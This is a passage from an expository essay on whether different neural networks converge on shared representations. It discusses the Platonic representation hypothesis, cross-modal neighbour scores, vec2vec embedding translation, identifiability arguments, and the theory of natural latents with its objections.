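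The neighbour score also depends on the dataset. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that agreement between image and text models drops as the dataset grows while k stays fixed. The models agree on coarse categories almost as well as two models of the same modality do, but less well on the order within a category. Richer captions increase agreement only up to a point. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) finds that more capable newer models still agree better across modalities if the captions are clean and informative. Agreement across modalities remains far below agreement within a modality.

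### A theorem about shared pairs

Huh and colleagues support their hypothesis with an idealised model in which images and texts are one-to-one functions of the same discrete events. A contrastive learner that recognises which events occur close together in time learns inner products that measure how much more often two events co-occur than chance would predict. These statistics are the same for images and texts, so a learner trained on images and one trained on texts end up with the same inner products, apart from a constant.

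*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a related theorem for the family of methods that includes LeJEPA. Suppose that every image and every text determines the state of the world behind it, and that the training pairs link the same states equally often in both modalities. The training loss, written as a function of the world state, is then the same for the image encoder and the text encoder. If its minimum is unique up to a rotation, both encoders learn the same representation up to a rotation.

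The requirement on pairs is hard to meet. Two independent photographs of a scene share only the scene, whereas two crops of one photograph also share its lighting and viewpoint. If the crops preserve the lighting better than some aspect of the scene, the encoder may use a dimension for lighting, and no rotation can match that dimension to anything in a text model. Balestriero and LeCun argue that next-token prediction has the same problem, because the beginning and the continuation of a document share more than the state of the world they describe.

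To test this, they trained text encoders on pairs of descriptions of the same scene, then measured the encoders' agreement with the vision model DINOv2 on the Wikipedia benchmark, with k = 10.

| Text model | Neighbour score |
|---|---|
| Encoder trained on paired descriptions, 21.6 million samples | 0.109 |
| Next-token prediction on the same texts, 900 million samples | 0.111 |
| Text encoder of CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 0.124 |
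| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.154 |
| Encoder trained on paired descriptions, 900 million samples | 0.184 |

The best encoder had 109 million parameters, about 660 times fewer than Qwen2.5-72B, so the choice of pairs clearly matters. But a rotation preserves neighbours, so two encoders that met the theorem's conditions would score 1. The experiment doesn't meet those conditions, because DINOv2 learned from crops of single photographs and a caption omits much of what a photograph shows.

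### Translation without paired examples

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested the stronger claim that one text model's vectors can be translated into another's without any text that both have encoded. Their method, vec2vec, starts with a million vectors from each model, computed from different texts. It trains networks to map both sets into a common space and back out. It also trains other networks to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, which pushes the translations towards the distribution of the target model's vectors. The training penalises translations that change the relations between vectors or fail to return the original vector when reversed.

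The researchers then measured how often a translated vector was closest to the correct one among 8,192 candidates. On texts like those in the training data, this accuracy was between 82% and 100% for all 20 combinations of source and target model. Six combinations were easy because the models' vectors matched almost perfectly even without translation. For the other 14, accuracy without translation was about zero.

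Accuracy was often much lower on medical records, falling from 99% to 60% for translation from the model Granite to GTR and from 84% to 1% for translation from GTR to E5. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

Translation without paired examples is possible only if the vectors have a similar and sufficiently irregular distribution in both spaces. If they formed a round Gaussian cloud, every rotation would fit equally well, as in factor analysis. The success of vec2vec is therefore good evidence that these text models share much of their geometry. But the method translates whole vectors, so it doesn't show that the models divide their information into the same concepts.

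### The argument in five premises

Similarity scores can show that learners agree, but not why they would have to. Identifiability theory suggests an argument with five premises:

1. The learners face the same observables.
2. Each learner predicts them well.
3. The learners' data or assumptions meet an identifying condition.
4. The transformation that remains between their representations is harmless.
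5. The variables they share are also the ones humans use.

The Platonic hypothesis needs only the first four. The fifth is necessary for anyone who hopes to find human concepts inside a network.

The first premise is plausible for two language models trained on much of the same web text, but not for images and captions. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and note that an image could hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the information two kinds of input share limits how similar their representations can be.

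Two models can both predict well without making the same predictions, which matters for the second premise. Even nearly equal predictions do not guarantee similar representations. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared ten language models by how each one ranks pairs of texts from similar to dissimilar. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 when similarity meant having similar next-token probabilities, and 0.62 when it meant having similar activations in a middle layer. The higher figure measures agreement in predictions, so it supports the second premise rather than the argument's conclusion.

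The third premise has the least support. Language models have enough tokens to meet the diversity condition, but the theorem that uses this condition covers only the last layer and does not show that the representation matches the true factors. The theorems that do guarantee recovery of the true factors rely on assumptions about the data that are hard to verify, and some of the methods based on them failed on the light tunnel.

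Reizinger and colleagues nevertheless argue that identifiability can explain convergence in self-supervised learning. Several training objectives that look different turn out to be forms of cross-entropy, which would explain why they lead to similar representations. But the theory omits training dynamics, including the role of the initial weights, and can't explain why some methods train faster than others. It also assumes unlimited data, so it can't be used to determine how much the size of a dataset or batch matters. Larger datasets might help only because they are more varied. Reizinger and colleagues call for a broader "singular identifiability theory" that would cover the whole training process.

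They also point out that different augmentations may have different "Platonic ideals", because augmentations determine which latent variables are identifiable. Some of the observed convergence could therefore reflect engineers' shared habits. Huh and colleagues mention the similar possibility that researchers' preferences and the available hardware push AI systems towards similar designs.

Whether the remaining transformation is harmless depends on the task. Balestriero and LeCun used a single linear map, designed to act like a rotation, to connect image encoders to a language model fine-tuned only on text. The combined system could caption images, although they fitted only the map to image–caption pairs. They also proved that k suitable pairs are enough to determine a rotation in k dimensions, so the ambiguity is easy to remove for captioning. But if both representations mix the white square's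 position with its size, aligning them shows only that they contain the same mixture and does not separate the two factors.

On the fifth premise, Picozzi compared language models' sentence completions with people's. The average squared distance between the meanings of the two sets of completions fell from about 0.34 for a model with 70 million parameters to 0.30 for one with 2.8 billion. But language models learn from human text, so they would pick up human distinctions even if no other learner had a reason to make them. Picozzi also found a rank correlation of 0.39 between the representations of language models and a vision model trained without language. This is somewhat better evidence, although people usually choose what to photograph.

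### The guarantee for natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell start with a single latent variable instead of a whole representation. They ask when one learner can be sure that any other learner's latents contain the same information.

Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂. In each of their models, X₁ and X₂ are independent given a latent variable, a condition that Wentworth and Lorell call mediation. Alice's latent Λ is *natural* if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that either observable alone determines it. If Λ is natural, it must be a function of whatever latent Bob uses.

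To see why, write Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and let M be Bob's latent. Given M, the observables are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Since they are always equal, Λ is independent of itself given M, and a variable that is independent of itself must be constant. Λ therefore has only one possible value for each value of M.

Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could choose X₁ itself as the latent, because nothing about X₁ remains uncertain once X₁ is known. If Λ is a function of every latent Bob could choose, it must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂.

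The standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ describe the molecules in two well-separated regions. Either region is enough to estimate the temperature precisely, and once the temperature is known, the details of one region provide almost no further information about the other. Temperature is therefore approximately natural. Any model that explains why the two regions resemble each other must contain temperature in some form, whether in kelvins, in degrees Fahrenheit or as part of a longer list of numbers.

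The theorem allows for errors in both conditions. If Bob's latent has a mediation error of ε₁ bits, and each observable leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records which side came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, and the batches are independent given the bias. The theorem therefore implies that the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

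### Shared information without shared concepts

Suppose two photographs show the same white square against backgrounds that vary independently. Position and size together form a natural latent, because each photograph reveals both and the photographs have nothing else in common. The left and right edges also form one, since they are an invertible function of position and size. The theorem guarantees that Alice and Bob share this information, but they may express it differently.

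It therefore does not contradict the impossibility theorem for nonlinear mixtures. The alternative factors in that theorem are invertible functions of the true ones, so each set determines the other. Neither result determines how to divide the information into concepts.

Choosing different observables can sometimes separate position from size. If the photographs show two squares at the same position with independent sizes, position alone is a natural latent. Comparing such pairs can isolate a factor, much as comparing pairs that share different factors does in self-supervised learning. However, Wentworth and Lorell explicitly assume that Alice and Bob can agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, so part of the agreement about concepts comes from this assumption.

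The theorem also doesn't require Bob to have a separate variable for Λ. If Bob's latent is a complete description of the molecules in one region of the gas, that description determines the temperature, but Bob might never calculate it. Wentworth and Lorell give two plausible reasons, which are not part of the proof, to expect learners to represent natural latents explicitly. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a learner with limited capacity would save space by using it. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, which makes it useful to a learner that cannot rely on any single input.

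This argument has less demanding assumptions than the five premises. Alice and Bob must agree only about X₁ and X₂, and they can use any architecture or training method that leads to mediation. But their latents may differ by any invertible transformation, so they may not be linearly related. The argument also leaves open whether human concepts are natural latents. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts that everyday concepts such as cars and trees will require more complicated structures built from several natural latents.

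### Objections and replies

One objection is that natural latents may not exist. In the exact case, X₁ and X₂ must always satisfy f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). If every combination of their values is possible, both functions must be constant, so Λ contains no information. Approximate versions can also fail, as with two fair coins that match 90% of the time. If the first coin is the latent, the second leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. If there is no latent, 0.53 bits of dependence remain unexplained.

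Wentworth and Lorell accept that natural latents do not always exist, but reply that grouping observations often helps. A single roll of a biased die gives little information about the bias, but two batches of 500 rolls give nearly the same estimate of it. The theory therefore works best for quantities, such as temperature, that affect many observations.

A more technical problem arises when Alice and Bob make slightly different predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which a channel receives a message of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the message, and Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits, which is small compared with a million. The whole message is an almost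 exactly natural latent for Alice, while for Bob an empty latent is almost exactly natural, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. The two latents differ by a million bits of information.

*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* replies that the agents could settle such differences by experiment. In this example, a single transmission would be enough. Some commenters on the counterexample doubt that robustness is desirable, because a little decisive evidence should sometimes change the concepts one uses.

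There are also mathematical repairs. One is to require that the latent stay natural when the weights of a mixture change. According to *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, such a latent is also natural for each component of the mixture. Another is to give both agents a universal prior, which assigns some probability to every computable hypothesis. According to a reply in the discussion of *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, the difference between the agents' priors then simply adds to the error.

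In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) studies a similar question for world models, which use hidden states to predict how an environment responds to actions. If the models are linear and finite-dimensional, a small change in the environment's behaviour causes only a proportionally small change in the smallest model that reproduces it. A similar result holds for models in which the last state, action and observation determine the next hidden state. Without such restrictions, even models of the same simple behaviour can have very different structures, so convergence depends on restricting the form of the model, as it does in identifiability theory.

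The remaining objection is that learners rarely have the same data. A commenter on *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* asks how one agent could explain something to another agent that has never needed a latent variable for it. The reply in the discussion of *Why Care About Natural Latents?* is that Alice and Bob need to agree only about part of the world, and may have learned about it from different sources. This lets the theorem apply more widely, but does not help with information that only one of them has.

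Learners may also care about different latents. In another comment on *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, a reader worries that the world contains a vast number of latents, most of them irrelevant, and that natural latents do not single out the important ones. The reply is that latents spread over a larger part of the world are more likely to matter to any given agent, although an agent that often meets one particular cat has reason to track that cat's features too. A further reply was that a mouse needs to avoid the cat every time, and that the attributes all cats share are not the ones that matter most. The identifiable groupings also depend on the available interventions, so two learners that share a natural latent may still divide it differently if they can change different things.
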